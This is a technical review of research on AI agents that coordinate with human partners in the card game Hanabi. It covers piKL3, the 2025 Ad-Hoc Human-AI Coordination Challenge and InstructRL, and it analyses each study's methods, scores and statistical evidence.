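| Step | Anchor | Lambda | Extra points that a 100-to-1 preference offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a model of human partners | The clone | Around 1, 2, 5 and 10 | 4.6, 9.2, 23 and 46 |
| Train a best response | The clone | 0.1 | 0.46 |
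| Search during the game | The best response | 2 | 9.2 |

#### A human model with several skill levels

To give the best response stronger partners to practice with, Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 new games in which both players used search anchored to the clone. Before each game, each player independently drew a lambda from one of four ranges centered on 1, 2, 5 and 10. The researchers then trained a new network to imitate these players. The network receives the center of the player's range as an input, so a researcher can choose how strongly it plays.

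Hu and colleagues could have repeated this process, using the new network to simulate later moves while keeping the original clone as the anchor, but one round was enough for Hanabi. Even with one round, a single game took about five minutes on one graphics processor, and the full set took 42 hours on 500 processors.

The resulting model averaged between 21.81 and 22.66 points when playing with itself, depending on the lambda input, compared with 19.72 for the clone. At its weakest setting, it scored almost six points more than the average human game in the data, which suggests that it can represent competent and very strong players but not beginners.

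#### A best response that breaks ties the human way

The next step trains an agent with this model as its partner, which picks a new skill level for every game. The agent learns Q-values by a version of Q-learning, a standard method that updates its estimates after every action. If an action a in situation s yields a reward r and leads to situation s′, the method moves the estimate Q(s, a) toward

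r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that maximizes Q(s′, a′) + λ ln τ(a′ | s′).

Here γ determines how much later rewards count, and τ is the clone. Ordinary Q-learning chooses a′ by its Q-value alone. The penalty affects the choice of action but not the reward, so the Q-values still estimate real Hanabi points.

With lambda at 0.1, the agent may choose a move that people make 100 times as often as another even if the rarer move is worth up to 0.46 points more. If people make it only twice as often, the limit is 0.07 points. The agent can therefore correct any human mistake that loses a full point unless the better move is extremely rare. These limits apply to each decision, so following people repeatedly could lose more points over a whole game.

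The penalty also discourages, but does not rule out, strange moves that happen to draw a useful reply from the simulated partner. For example, if people make a move a thousand times less often than a normal one, the agent uses it only if it is worth at least 0.69 points more.

When playing with the human model, the best response averaged 22.99 points at the model's weakest setting and 23.34 at its strongest.

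#### Search during the game

People may lead the agent into situations that never came up in training, where a neural network's choices can be arbitrarily bad. Simulating a few moves is often enough to reveal a serious mistake, so piKL3 runs 5,000 simulations before each move in a real game. In these simulations, the best response makes the agent's later decisions, and a version of the human model makes its partner's. This version doesn't take a skill level as input, so the agent doesn't need to estimate how good its partner is.

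The anchor in this step is the best response rather than the clone. With lambda at 2, search rarely changes the agent's choice unless the alternative is much better. Human play still influences the decision through the training of the best response and the predictions about the partner.

### A trial with 56 testers

Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with a plain best response, which they had trained with the original clone and without a penalty or search. They recruited 56 testers through Reddit, Twitter, Facebook ads, the Board Game Arena forum and two Discord groups. Each tester played one game with each agent and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours.

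The players could not chat and had random usernames. Both agents also waited longer to move when their Q-values were close, to make them harder to tell from people. The testers rated their own skill. The table gives average scores with one standard error.

| Testers | With human experts | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
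| Newcomers (2) | 0 | 0 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

The trial does not show that piKL3 was better than the plain best response. piKL3's lead of 0.45 points is much smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 1.8 if the scores are independent. Over 56 games, the lead totals 25 points, and 20 of those came from the two newcomers. Among beginners and intermediate players, the plain best response did slightly better.

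Hu and colleagues also report that piKL3 outperformed the human experts. Its lead was 2.64 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so chance could explain it. Every tester played with every partner, which might allow a more precise comparison, but the paper does not report one.

The experts' scores depended heavily on which testers they played with. With the 40 beginners and intermediate players, the human experts averaged about 12.3 points, piKL3 16.8 and the plain best response 17.5. The experts may have used conventions that these players didn't know, while both agents had learned from a broad range of people. Hu and colleagues add that advanced players don't often choose the standard two-player game and mostly play with people they know, with whom they can refine their strategies afterward.

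Experts playing with other experts averaged 23.14. Neither agent came close, although 14 games are too few to measure the difference well. Expert communities have settled on a few sets of conventions, which their members can recognize quickly. Experts also tend to play on sites other than Board Game Arena, so the anchor contained relatively little of their play.

Among expert testers, piKL3's 2.36-point lead over the plain best response could largely come from one game, because a single lost game can change an expert average by more than 1.5 points. The averages and standard errors are consistent with experts losing three games with the plain best response and two with piKL3.

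### Repeated games with experts

Because piKL3's human model represents strong players, Hu and colleagues expected it to help most with experts. They tested this in a second trial, where each expert alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point.

| Agent | Games | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
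| Plain best response | 111 | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.52% ± 3.96% |
| piKL3 | 113 | 22.23 ± 0.52 | 31.86% ± 4.38% |

The difference of about one point is substantial because each additional point is harder to earn near the maximum. In self-play training, improving an agent from 20 to 21 points takes about as much time and data as training it from scratch to reach 20. In these games, piKL3 reduced the average shortfall from a perfect score by about 27%.

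The statistical evidence is weaker. Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games, and call the results "strongly suggestive". These values match the published standard errors only if the tests are one-sided, meaning they test only whether piKL3 is better. Two-sided tests give about 0.19 and 0.11. These calculations also treat every game as independent, although each expert could play up to 20 games and some experts were probably better partners than others.

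The experts could also learn an agent's habits from one game to the next. Both agents averaged about three to four points more than they had with expert testers in the first trial. Practice is a plausible reason for some of the improvement, although the two groups of experts may have differed and the earlier averages are imprecise. This trial therefore measures how well an agent plays with experts who can get used to it, rather than how well it coordinates with them in their first game together.

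### How much the plain best response overfitted

The plain best response averaged 6.46 points less with the testers than with its own clone. Overfitting may explain only part of this drop, because human experts scored even lower with the same testers. But in the repeated games, the best response averaged about two points less with experts than with the clone, even though the clone is a weaker partner. With the 14 expert testers, it averaged 6.2 points less than the human experts did (standard error about 2.5).

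Before the trials began, the plain best response scored 23.19 with its clone, while piKL3's best response scored 22.99 with the weakest setting of its human model. The clone is a weaker player than that model, so one would expect the score with it to be lower. Hu and colleagues suspected that the plain best response had learned to exploit the clone's flaws.

Hu and colleagues also note that agents trained without human data had scored about 16 with a similar clone, while their own agents scored about 23. They did not consider the comparison fair, since their agents had trained with models of the same players.

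### Which part of piKL3 helped

The trials compare two complete systems. The plain best response trains with a different partner from piKL3's, has no penalty during training, and does not search during the game. Any of these could explain the one-point difference with experts. Hu and colleagues could not run enough games to test each part separately.

Search alone could plausibly explain the difference between the agents. In earlier experiments by Jacob and colleagues, adding search with a lambda of 2 to one of two clones raised the pair's greedy score from 19.72 to 22.41. A trained best response makes fewer mistakes, so it has less to gain from search, but even a fraction of this improvement would account for the difference.

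To isolate the penalty's effect, researchers could train two best responses with the same human model, one with lambda at 0.1 and one with lambda at zero, and give them the same search. If scores varied as much as they did in the repeated games, the trial would need about 540 independent games per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. That is nearly five times as many as Hu and colleagues collected.

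The comparison between DNVI and Diplodocus in Diplomacy is still better evidence that the penalty itself helps, although the partners there were programs. The Hanabi trials are consistent with that result, but they mainly show that agents trained with models of people can work well with people.

### What the anchor may leave out

Even a very large dataset may contain too few examples of a rare convention. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 games from the hanab.live community. It reproduced the common convention of playing a card after a color hint, but not the finesse, in which a player responds to a hint about one card by playing a different one. When the clone made such plays, they failed about as often as expected from the literal meaning of the hints alone.

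It's unclear from that experiment whether a clone trained on 240,000 games would keep the finesse. More data made clones of artificial agents more faithful, but Board Game Arena players may use the finesse less often than the hanab.live community does. If the clone doesn't learn such a convention, the penalty form of anchoring discourages the agent from using it, and the simulated-partner form gives no benefit for using it because the partner doesn't understand it.

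Hu and colleagues suggest adapting the regularization to each partner over repeated games, which might help an agent learn conventions that the average player doesn't use. They consider the method's main limitation to be its need for a large dataset. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* later called for techniques that make better use of limited human data.

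## Hanabi with few human games: the 2025 Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Few cooperative tasks have a record of human play as large as the 240,000 games used for piKL3. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, which Tin Dizdarević, Ravi Hammond and colleagues published in 2025, tests how much human play helps when an agent has only about a thousand games to learn from. Entrants can train a Hanabi agent with this small dataset or ignore it. The agent then plays 1,000 games with human proxies trained on far more data. In an optional second task, the agent predicts people's moves in games it has not seen.

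### The public and private games

The data come from hanab.live and include 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. The players all followed the site's H-Group conventions, but the games still vary in style because these conventions are a collection of techniques that players mix according to their strength.

The two-player games average 23.09 points, compared with 15.88 for the Board Game Arena games used for piKL3. Selection probably explains part of this difference. The lowest two-player score is 1, so the dataset seems to exclude games in which the team lost all its lives.

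The public dataset has 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. In each setting, 1,000 games are for training and the rest are for validation. The organizers keep everything else private, including the test games for the prediction task.

### A clone, then self-play held close to it

Dizdarević and colleagues built four proxies, two for each number of players. They first trained a clone on the private games, shuffling the colors. After each pass through the data, they had the clone play 5,000 games with itself and kept the version with the highest average score.

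A copy of the clone then trained by self-play, with the original as a fixed anchor. This second stage minimizes

(1 − λ) L + λ KL(τ, π),

where L is the usual reinforcement learning loss, τ is the clone and π is the proxy. The team calls the whole procedure HDR-IPPO, for human-data-regularized independent proximal policy optimization. Lambda was 0.2 or 0.3 for the two-player proxies and 0.1 or 0.15 for the three-player ones. It is a share of the training loss here rather than an amount of reward, so it has no direct equivalent in Hanabi points.

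| Proxy | Players | Clone's self-play score | Proxy's self-play score | Clone's games ending on zero | Proxy's games ending on zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 19.6 | 22.55 | 11.4% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 2 | 19.0 | 22.97 | 17.7% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 3 | 5.2 | 20.88 | 75.8% | 0.34% |
| 4 | 3 | 7.3 | 21.21 | 66.0% | 0.20% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from scoring zero in fewer games. In their other games, the clones averaged about 22 to 23 points with two players and 21.5 with three, about the same as the proxies. The two-player proxies average 22.76. The challenge's results list 20.86 for the three-player proxies, slightly below the 21.05 that this table implies.

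The team also tested the penalty on its own. They started several two-player agents from one clone and changed only lambda:

| Lambda | Accuracy on human test games | Perfect games in self-play | Games ending on zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 27.0% | 0% |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 32.0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 63.4% | 36.4% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 65.6% | 31.3% | 0.06% |
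| 0.5 | 66.3% | 25.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 66.8% | 23.3% | 2.3% |

The clone had an accuracy of 67.4% and averaged 19.53 with a copy of itself. Every agent beat that score, and the best, with a lambda of 0.13, averaged 23.42. But the agents with a lambda of 0 or 0.01 coordinated poorly with the clone.

This comparison isolates the penalty's effect better than the one between DNVI and Diplodocus, because the agents share their starting weights and all other settings. It clearly shows that starting from human play does not prevent drift. It is weaker evidence about coordination, because the partner was the same clone that the penalty keeps the agent close to. The unanchored agent's low rate of perfect games probably reflects poor training rather than a natural limit, because self-play agents in other Hanabi experiments average about 24 points.

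### Do the proxies play like people?

The proxies' most likely action matched the human one in 63% of two-player decisions and 44% of three-player decisions. The clones' matched in 67% and 51%, so the self-play stage moved the proxies somewhat away from human play, especially with three players. Cross-entropy rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with two players and from 0.54 to 0.62 with three.

These losses look too low for the accuracies. A loss of 0.62 means that the model typically gave the human action a probability of about 54%, yet its most probable action differed from the human's 56% of the time. The average loss may be low because it includes other players' turns, when the model has no choice to make. The losses are still useful for ranking methods that play with the same number of partners.

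Dizdarević and colleagues also compared how often the proxies and humans gave hints when they could, and how much they knew about the cards they played. Both of the proxies' averages were within 0.03 of the human ones, on scales from 0 to 1. Many different strategies could produce such averages, so this is a weak test. In a more specific test, the researchers went through a single game of 66 moves and found that 88% followed H-Group conventions. The mistakes included three turns on which a player should have played a blue 3 but didn't.

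Finally, the proxies worked well with the clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies. This shows that the proxies kept enough of the clone's conventions to support it, but the test cannot reveal habits that both the clone and the proxies lack.

The team hosts the proxies on a server because an entrant who had a copy could train against it and exploit its errors. Entrants register their experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run. During the games, their agent receives only the information a player would have. In some three-player games, the entrant's agent takes two of the three seats, so the score in those games partly measures how well the agent coordinates with itself.

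### The results

One baseline, fictitious co-play, trains a best response to a population of self-play agents, in this case 36 agents, each at four stages of training. Another, DeepSeek-R1, is a general-purpose language model that chose moves from a written description of the game. In some games, its prompt also explained the H-Group conventions.

| Method | Human games for training | Two players: mean (median) | Two players: loss | Three players: mean (median) | Three players: loss |
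|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | None | 21.04 (22) | 1.33 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 (16) | 3.52 | 11.55 (6) | 5.97 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 (19) | 7.81 | 12.87 (18) | 6.40 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 (14) | 12.60 | 6.34 (0) | 8.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | None | 9.91 (0) | Not tested | 14.62 (18) | Not tested |
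| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 (0) | Not tested | 14.38 (18) | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 (20) | 10.82 | 11.89 (12) | 29.89 |
| HDR-IPPO | 1,000 | 12.76 (15) | 0.96 | 14.03 (16) | 0.80 |
| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 (0) | 0.86 | 3.31 (0) | 0.70 |
| Best response to a clone | Private dataset | 22.59 (23) | 5.00 | 18.80 (19) | 7.53 |
| Human proxies | Private dataset | 22.76 (23) | 0.54 | 20.86 (21) | 0.62 |

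A draft announcement from the AH2AC2 project, which takes its name from the challenge's initials, lists these same baselines and no outside entries.

With two players, off-belief learning scored 1.63 points higher than the best method that learned from the public games, a gap too large to be luck over 1,000 games. The team had no trained off-belief agent for three players, so it did not make that comparison.

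### Why off-belief learning did so well

Off-belief learning finds many of this community's conventions without using its games. Fukushima and Puphal sorted plays into 21 kinds of situation and measured how much less often plays failed in each than the literal content of the hints would predict. In 11 of them, people beat the prediction by more than any level of off-belief learning did. In the other ten, the first level differed from people by an average of 15.9 percentage points and the second by only 4.1, and the fifth was not significantly closer than the second.

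People's advantage came mostly from indirect hints, such as the finesse. These account for only about 1.9% of plays in the challenge's public two-player games, or roughly one play every two games, so an agent can miss them and still score well.

The challenge's proxies were also more reliable partners than the clones in earlier studies. Fourth-level agents had averaged 16.76 points with a clone of Board Game Arena players. The proxies almost never lose a game with each other, so they probably waste fewer points when their partner plays sensibly.

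Some of the off-belief agent's lead may come from its memory and have nothing to do with human data. Its network retains information from the whole game, while the best response to the clone used a simpler network that takes only the current observation as input. Memory matters in Hanabi because the meaning of a hint often depends on what happened before it. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found that agents without memory were much harder to make compatible with one another.

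### What a thousand games added

Comparing the best response with ordinary self-play gives the fairest estimate of the human data's value, because both used the same network and reinforcement learning settings. Practice with a clone trained on 1,000 games raised the average score from 10.16 to 19.41 with two players, and from 6.34 to 11.89 with three. The private dataset, about 100 times larger with two players and 46 times larger with three, raised it to 22.59 and 18.80. The first thousand games therefore provided about three quarters of the total gain with two players, but less than half with three. The estimate is rough because the team trained only one ordinary self-play agent, and other runs might have settled on conventions that worked better or worse.

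With two players, HDR-IPPO gained much less from the same games. Its anchor was a clone that matched only 46% of human actions, and the clone's choices in unfamiliar positions would often have been guesses. The penalty pulls the agent toward those guesses as strongly as toward real conventions. A best response, by contrast, can correct a bad habit in its own play while learning to cope with it in its partner.

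With three players, HDR-IPPO did better than the best response. This may be because the three-player clones lost most of their games, even when trained on the private dataset, and so could teach an agent little about good teamwork. The two methods also used different networks, so neither comparison shows whether a penalty or a simulated partner makes better use of scarce data.

The results also show that how well an agent predicts human actions can reveal little about how well it cooperates. In both settings, the small clone had the lowest cross-entropy loss of any entrant and the lowest score. Cross-entropy exaggerates the best response's inaccuracy, because it heavily penalizes an agent that is confident in one action when a person chose another. But accuracy gives the same order. With two players, the clone matched 46% of human actions, HDR-IPPO 40% and the best response 25%, the reverse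 of their order by score, and the best response scored 17 points more than the clone.

None of the baselines used the public games to adjust an agent trained with off-belief learning. Doing so would test more directly whether such an agent can learn from a thousand games the conventions that off-belief learning misses.

### Later methods and language models

The ordinary self-play baseline was probably weaker than it needed to be. Forkel and colleagues trained similar agents with a larger entropy bonus, a reward for choosing actions more randomly. The bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform anchor. After training, the agents always took their most probable action.

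In two-player Hanabi, raising the bonus from the challenge baseline's 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score between separate runs from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score fell by only 0.03 points. With three players, the cross-play score rose from 3.57 to 24.28. The paper also proves, for a simplified form of training, that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy. That policy can be poor, as happened in Yokai, another cooperative card game.

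These results concern agents playing with each other. An entropy bonus does not favor any human convention, and cross-play scores do not reliably predict how well agents play with people. Still, the results raise the standard that a method using human data should have to beat. Forkel and colleagues also trained fourth-level off-belief agents for three players, which averaged 24.47 in cross-play. Such an agent could fill the gap in the challenge's table.

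Language models offer another source of human conventions, since people have written about how to play Hanabi. Explaining the H-Group system to DeepSeek-R1 raised its two-player average from 5.43 to 9.91, although at least half of its games still ended with a score of zero. In three-player games, it scored highest among methods without access to the private data, but it played only 100 games, and its lead of 0.59 points over HDR-IPPO is well within the likely error.

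The prompt may also have hurt the model's performance. The published three-player version swaps the starting numbers of hint tokens and lives, giving the team three hint tokens and eight lives, but then has the game end when all three lives are gone.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) extends the work on language models by testing them with several kinds of prompt in games of two to five players and training models on two new Hanabi datasets. Newer models can still follow different basic conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small Hanabi game in which Gemini 3 Pro named the rank 1 to get GPT 5.2 to play a red 1. The hint also touched a yellow 1 that the team no longer needed. Like many people, GPT 5.2 assumed that hints touch only useful cards, and it chose the yellow card when the team had one life left.

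### Human-regularized agents as judges

The challenge judges whether human data helps by using agents trained with a human penalty, which is circular. A similar method could still do badly, as HDR-IPPO with 1,000 games finished far behind off-belief learning. The circularity matters most for the rows that used the private dataset. The proxies' own score comes from playing with each other, and the stronger best response practiced with a clone trained on the same games as the proxies.

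That best response scored 1.55 points higher than off-belief learning, but the lead could disappear with human partners. In the earlier trials by Hu and colleagues, a plain best response averaged about two points less with experts than with its clone. A similar drop here would put the best response slightly below off-belief learning's 21.04, although off-belief learning might also score lower with people.

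The self-play stage creates another problem. Where the human data don't determine a choice, two copies of a proxy can settle on their own convention, and an agent that happens to use the same convention scores higher. This is a greater concern with three players, because the clones were so weak that much of the competent play had to come from reinforcement learning.

The proxies also represent only players who have learned the H-Group system. A high score suggests that an agent can work with those players, but casual players may not know the system. The proxies can respond to what has happened during a game, but unlike people, they don't learn from one game to the next.

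Some independent evidence supports off-belief learning's strong result. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* reported that many Hanabi players found the company's off-belief agents more intuitive partners than earlier agents, though it gave no figures. Agents based on off-belief learning also did well in the study in which 241 people rated their Hanabi partners.

Dizdarević and colleagues write that direct play with people is the ultimate validation of their proxies. They propose comparing people's scores and experiences when playing with a proxy and when playing with another person. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used a design that would suit this comparison, although its purpose was to develop questionnaires about teamwork. Each participant played two games of Hanabi with a person and two with each of two artificial agents, in an order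 that varied between participants. If one of the agents were a proxy, the same design could show whether people play as well with it as they do with each other. Ranking the challenge's methods would require a larger trial in which people also played with the agents evaluated with the proxies.

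## An agent trained to follow a written instruction

Explaining the H-Group conventions in a prompt nearly doubled DeepSeek-R1's two-player score in the Hanabi challenge, although the model had not learned from any of the challenge's recorded games. Many tasks have no recorded human play, but people can often say in a sentence or two how they would like a partner to act, and they commonly agree on this before they start working together. InstructRL, which Hu and Sadigh introduced in 2023, uses such an instruction to build an anchor policy. A language model judges which actions fit the instruction, and an agent then learns the task by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from the anchor policy.

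### Turning a sentence into an anchor policy

The language model needs three pieces of text: the instruction, a description of what the agent has just observed, and a description of an action it could take. The instruction stays the same throughout training, while a simple program writes the descriptions. The language model's response gives each action a a score l(a), and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

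τ(a) = exp[β l(a)] / Σ exp[β l(b)].

The sum runs over all legal actions b, and β controls how strongly differences in the scores affect the probabilities. The resulting policy τ is the language prior.

Hu and Sadigh obtained the scores differently in their two games. In Say-Select, where Alice names a number and the blindfolded Bob picks up a ball or quits, Bob's instruction was "I should select the same number as my partner". The prompt combined this with Alice's latest number and the start of a sentence about what Bob should select. GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, then scored each possible ending by its likelihood, with "0" standing for quitting.

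In Hanabi, the prompt contained the instruction, a written description of the partner's last action, and a question about one possible action, such as whether the agent should play its card at position A. The language model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. An action scored 1 if the model assigned "yes" a higher probability than "no", and 0 otherwise.

The agent can use this prior with either of two learning algorithms. The Q-learning version, instructQ, uses the same update as piKL3's best response but replaces the clone with the language prior. In training games, the agent takes the action with the highest Q + λ ln τ, apart from occasional random moves for exploration.

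The other version uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. InstructPPO minimizes

Σ { −ln π(aₜ | sₜ) Aₜ + λ KL(π, τ) },

where the sum runs over the turns of a game. Aₜ, the advantage, is the value of the chosen action minus the policy's average value in that situation. The first term makes good actions more likely, and the second penalizes departures from the prior. (The paper also prints an objective to maximize, in which a plus sign before the KL term would reward the agent for ignoring the instruction. The loss has the correct sign.)

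### The natural code in Say-Select

Only Bob had a language prior in the Say-Select experiment. Alice learned by ordinary Q-learning, and lambda was 0.25. In all ten training runs, the pair reached the natural code, in which Bob takes the ball Alice names and quits when she repeats a number. At least 120 codes score equally well, so luck cannot explain why every run reached this one.

Anchoring only Bob to the prior was enough because Alice adapts to him. Before Bob has learned how the numbers relate to reward, the prior largely determines which ball he takes. Alice therefore gets the most reward by naming the balls she wants him to pick up, and once she does, Bob's Q-values also favor picking up the ball she names.

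The stop signal, a repeated number, came from the reward. Bob's instruction doesn't mention quitting, and the prompt contained only Alice's latest number, so GPT-J could not have recognized a repeat. Its prior would normally favor taking the named ball even after a repeat. But that ball is now worth -1, and at a lambda of 0.25, a one-point loss outweighs the prior unless the prior makes taking the ball more than about 55 times as likely as quitting. A written instruction can leave out part of a convention if the reward is clear enough for the agent to learn the rest.

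### Two ways of using hints in Hanabi

In Hanabi, a player can use a hint to ask a partner to play a card or to keep one, such as the last remaining red 3 when the red stack isn't ready for it. Experienced players often avoid confusion by giving each type of hint its own purpose. In a color-based convention, naming a color means "play this" and naming a rank means "save this". A rank-based convention reverses the two.

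Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction based on color hints and one based on rank hints. Under the color instruction, the agent should play the specific cards that its partner identifies by color, and may hint color after its partner takes any other action. The rank instruction is the same with "color" and "rank" swapped. Neither instruction includes the fact that the other type of hint is for saving cards, so the agents had to find a use for it themselves.

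The language model's prompt described the partner's last action but not the cards in view, the stacks or the remaining lives. All the color hints an agent could give shared one description, as did all the rank hints. This left few enough questions that the researchers could ask them all and store the answers before training. The partner's last action has 321 possible descriptions: one for the start of the game, five for plays, five for discards, and 310 for hints, which can name any of five colors or five ranks and touch any of 31 combinations of cards. Pairing each of these with the 12 descriptions of the agent's possible actions gives 3,852 questions per instruction. The whole project cost about $200 in language model fees.

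They reduced each answer to 0 or 1 because the exact probabilities contained irrelevant preferences. For instance, after a rank hint about the cards at positions A and C, the model gave "yes" a probability of 4% for playing card B but less than 0.01% for playing E or F. None of these three cards had anything to do with the hint, so a penalty based on the exact probabilities would have favored B over E and F by accident.

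### How weak the push was

With β at 1, the softmax makes an action with a "yes" only e (about 2.7) times as likely as one with a "no". Suppose the partner has just named the color of a single card, and the agent has 20 legal actions. The prior gives playing that card a probability of 12.5% and each of the other actions 4.6%. An agent that followed this prior alone would ignore the hint most of the time.

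The penalty is correspondingly small. InstructQ began with lambda at 0.15, so a "yes" was worth 0.15 points more than a "no". By comparison, a 100-to-1 preference in piKL3's clone was worth 0.46 points to the best response. InstructQ then halved lambda after every 50,000 training updates, so the difference was only 0.009 points during the last 50,000 of its 250,000 updates. InstructPPO used a β of 2 and lowered lambda from 0.05 to 0.01 over 250,000 updates, then kept it there for another 500,000. As the two-convention game showed, players who have settled on a convention can keep it after lambda falls.

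Such a small push could work because training started from a policy that favored neither convention. Hu and Sadigh began with a first-level off-belief agent, which plays only cards it knows are safe and mixes color and rank hints evenly. In the two-convention game, players who start at 50/50 move to A if lambda is positive and the anchor favors A even slightly.

### What the instruction cost in score

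The researchers trained three agents with each method, with these average scores:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 23.96 | 23.77 |
| InstructQ, color | 23.78 | 23.77 |
| InstructQ, rank | 23.92 | 23.78 |
| PPO | 24.25 | 24.25 |
| InstructPPO, color | 24.25 | 24.23 |
| InstructPPO, rank | 24.10 | 24.08 |

The largest loss in self-play was 0.18 points out of 25. Standard errors ranged from 0.01 to 0.07, so some of the differences are probably real, but they are too small to matter to a human partner.

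Cross-play scores were just as high without an instruction, mostly because the shared starting policy led even the ordinary agents to nearly the same conventions in every run. The Hanabi experiment therefore tests whether an instruction can change the convention that training reaches. Only the Say-Select experiment tests whether an instruction can make separate runs agree when they otherwise would not.

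The instructions changed how the agents played. Over 1,000 self-play games, the ordinary Q-learning agent used both types of hint to point out playable cards, while the instructed agents strongly favored the type named in their instruction. Because an agent could give many color hints without anyone acting on them, Hu and Sadigh also checked what the agents knew about each card when they played it. The agents knew something about at least 98% of the cards they played, and the instructed agents relied much more on the kind of information their instruction specified.

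### Wrong answers and late instructions

The language model answered every question correctly under the original instructions, judged against a simple program that applied the same rules. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers also tried a shorter wording, which said only that the agent should play cards identified by color and "otherwise" hint color. The shorter wording produced 113 wrong answers for the color version and 110 for the rank version, about 3% of the total. In the color version, 109 of the errors came after a rank hint, when the model's answer was often that the agent should play a card. A person would probably not misread the instruction this way, but the shorter wording doesn't specify what a rank hint means.

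The errors made almost no difference. Agents trained with the shorter instructions scored 23.75 and 23.71 with agents trained on the original ones, compared with 23.80 and 23.77 when both were trained on the originals. In another test, the researchers flipped a random share of the answers. Agents trained with 10% to 15% of the answers wrong still coordinated well with agents trained on correct answers, but scores fell when more were wrong. The weak penalty helps explain this tolerance, because a wrong answer can never offset more than 0.15 points in a single decision. The reward can therefore correct a wrong answer that encourages a play likely to lose a life.

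Adding an instruction after training worked badly. Hu and Sadigh left the ordinary Q-learning agent's Q-values unchanged and added λ ln τ only when it chose its actions. When they paired it with the instructed agents, the best λ raised its score from 21.13 to 21.30 with the rank agent and from 21.86 to 22.04 with the color agent. These gains were hardly larger than their standard errors of about 0.1. The agent's score with a copy of itself fell steadily as λ increased.

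A likely reason is that the Q-values are still based on a partner who follows the old convention. The added prior makes the agent more likely to give color hints, but it doesn't change what the agent expects its partner to do with them. The piKL search in Hanabi avoids this problem by recalculating the Q-values before every move, and Cicero's anchor changes with each new message. InstructRL must be retrained for every new instruction, so it is impractical for a person who wants to change the plan halfway through a game.

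### Ten people, with and without the instruction

Hu and Sadigh then asked ten people to play three games each, in random order. Each person played one game with the ordinary Q-learning agent, one with either the color or the rank agent without seeing its instruction, and one with the other of these two after reading its instruction. A team that lost all three lives scored zero.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
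|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 |
| InstructQ, instruction hidden | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 |
| InstructQ, instruction shown | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 |

Agents trained with the language prior scored two points lower than the ordinary agent when people hadn't seen the instruction, but the standard error of this difference is about 4.7 points, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Showing people the instruction raised the average score by 10.9 points, with a standard error of about 3.9.

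Nearly all of that gain came from losing fewer games, presumably because people no longer played cards that the agent had meant them to save. In games where they didn't lose all their lives, people did about equally well with every partner, averaging 19.6 with the ordinary agent, 19.5 with the hidden instruction and 20.8 with the visible one.

Ten games per condition is a small sample for a result that depends on so few losses. A difference at least as large as one loss versus six would happen by chance at most about 6% of the time, according to a two-sided Fisher's exact test that treats the games as independent. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, even if its direction is plausible. The random order may also have reduced the benefit, because someone who had just read the color instruction could have guessed that the next agent preferred rank hints.

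The trial also lacks a condition in which people read a description of how the ordinary Q-learning agent plays, so its results can't separate the benefit of special training from the benefit of explaining any agent's play. The ordinary agent uses both types of hint to mean "play", so describing its habits accurately might take more than a sentence. Training with the prior may be useful chiefly because it produces an agent that a short sentence describes correctly. On a seven-point scale, participants gave an average of 6.00 to the statement that the agent's strategy satisfied its instruction, and 6.20 to the statement that the instruction helped them collaborate.

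When participants had seen the instruction, they also found the instructed agents easier to understand, more predictable and more trustworthy, although the agents' policies were the same either way. These ratings are weaker evidence than the scores, since people who have just read an explanation may feel they should have understood.

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), a study of a different task, 23 participants said in interviews that knowing how the agent planned its path and chose its targets was valuable because it let them anticipate its behavior and direct it with commands. Most found the two formulas behind the agent's priorities too complex to use during the game. The Hanabi instruction resembles the information participants found valuable, because it tells a person what to expect from the agent's next hint.

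#### Would people have guessed either convention?

Some Hanabi players might understand the color agent without an explanation. In the hanab.live games that Fukushima and Puphal examined, cards played right after a color hint about them failed 40.9 percentage points less often than expected from the hints' literal content alone. After a rank hint, the difference was 20.1 points. Color hints in this community therefore convey more beyond their literal content than rank hints do. Part of the gap may arise because the literal content of a rank hint is more informative. At the start of the game, for example, any 1 is safe to play.

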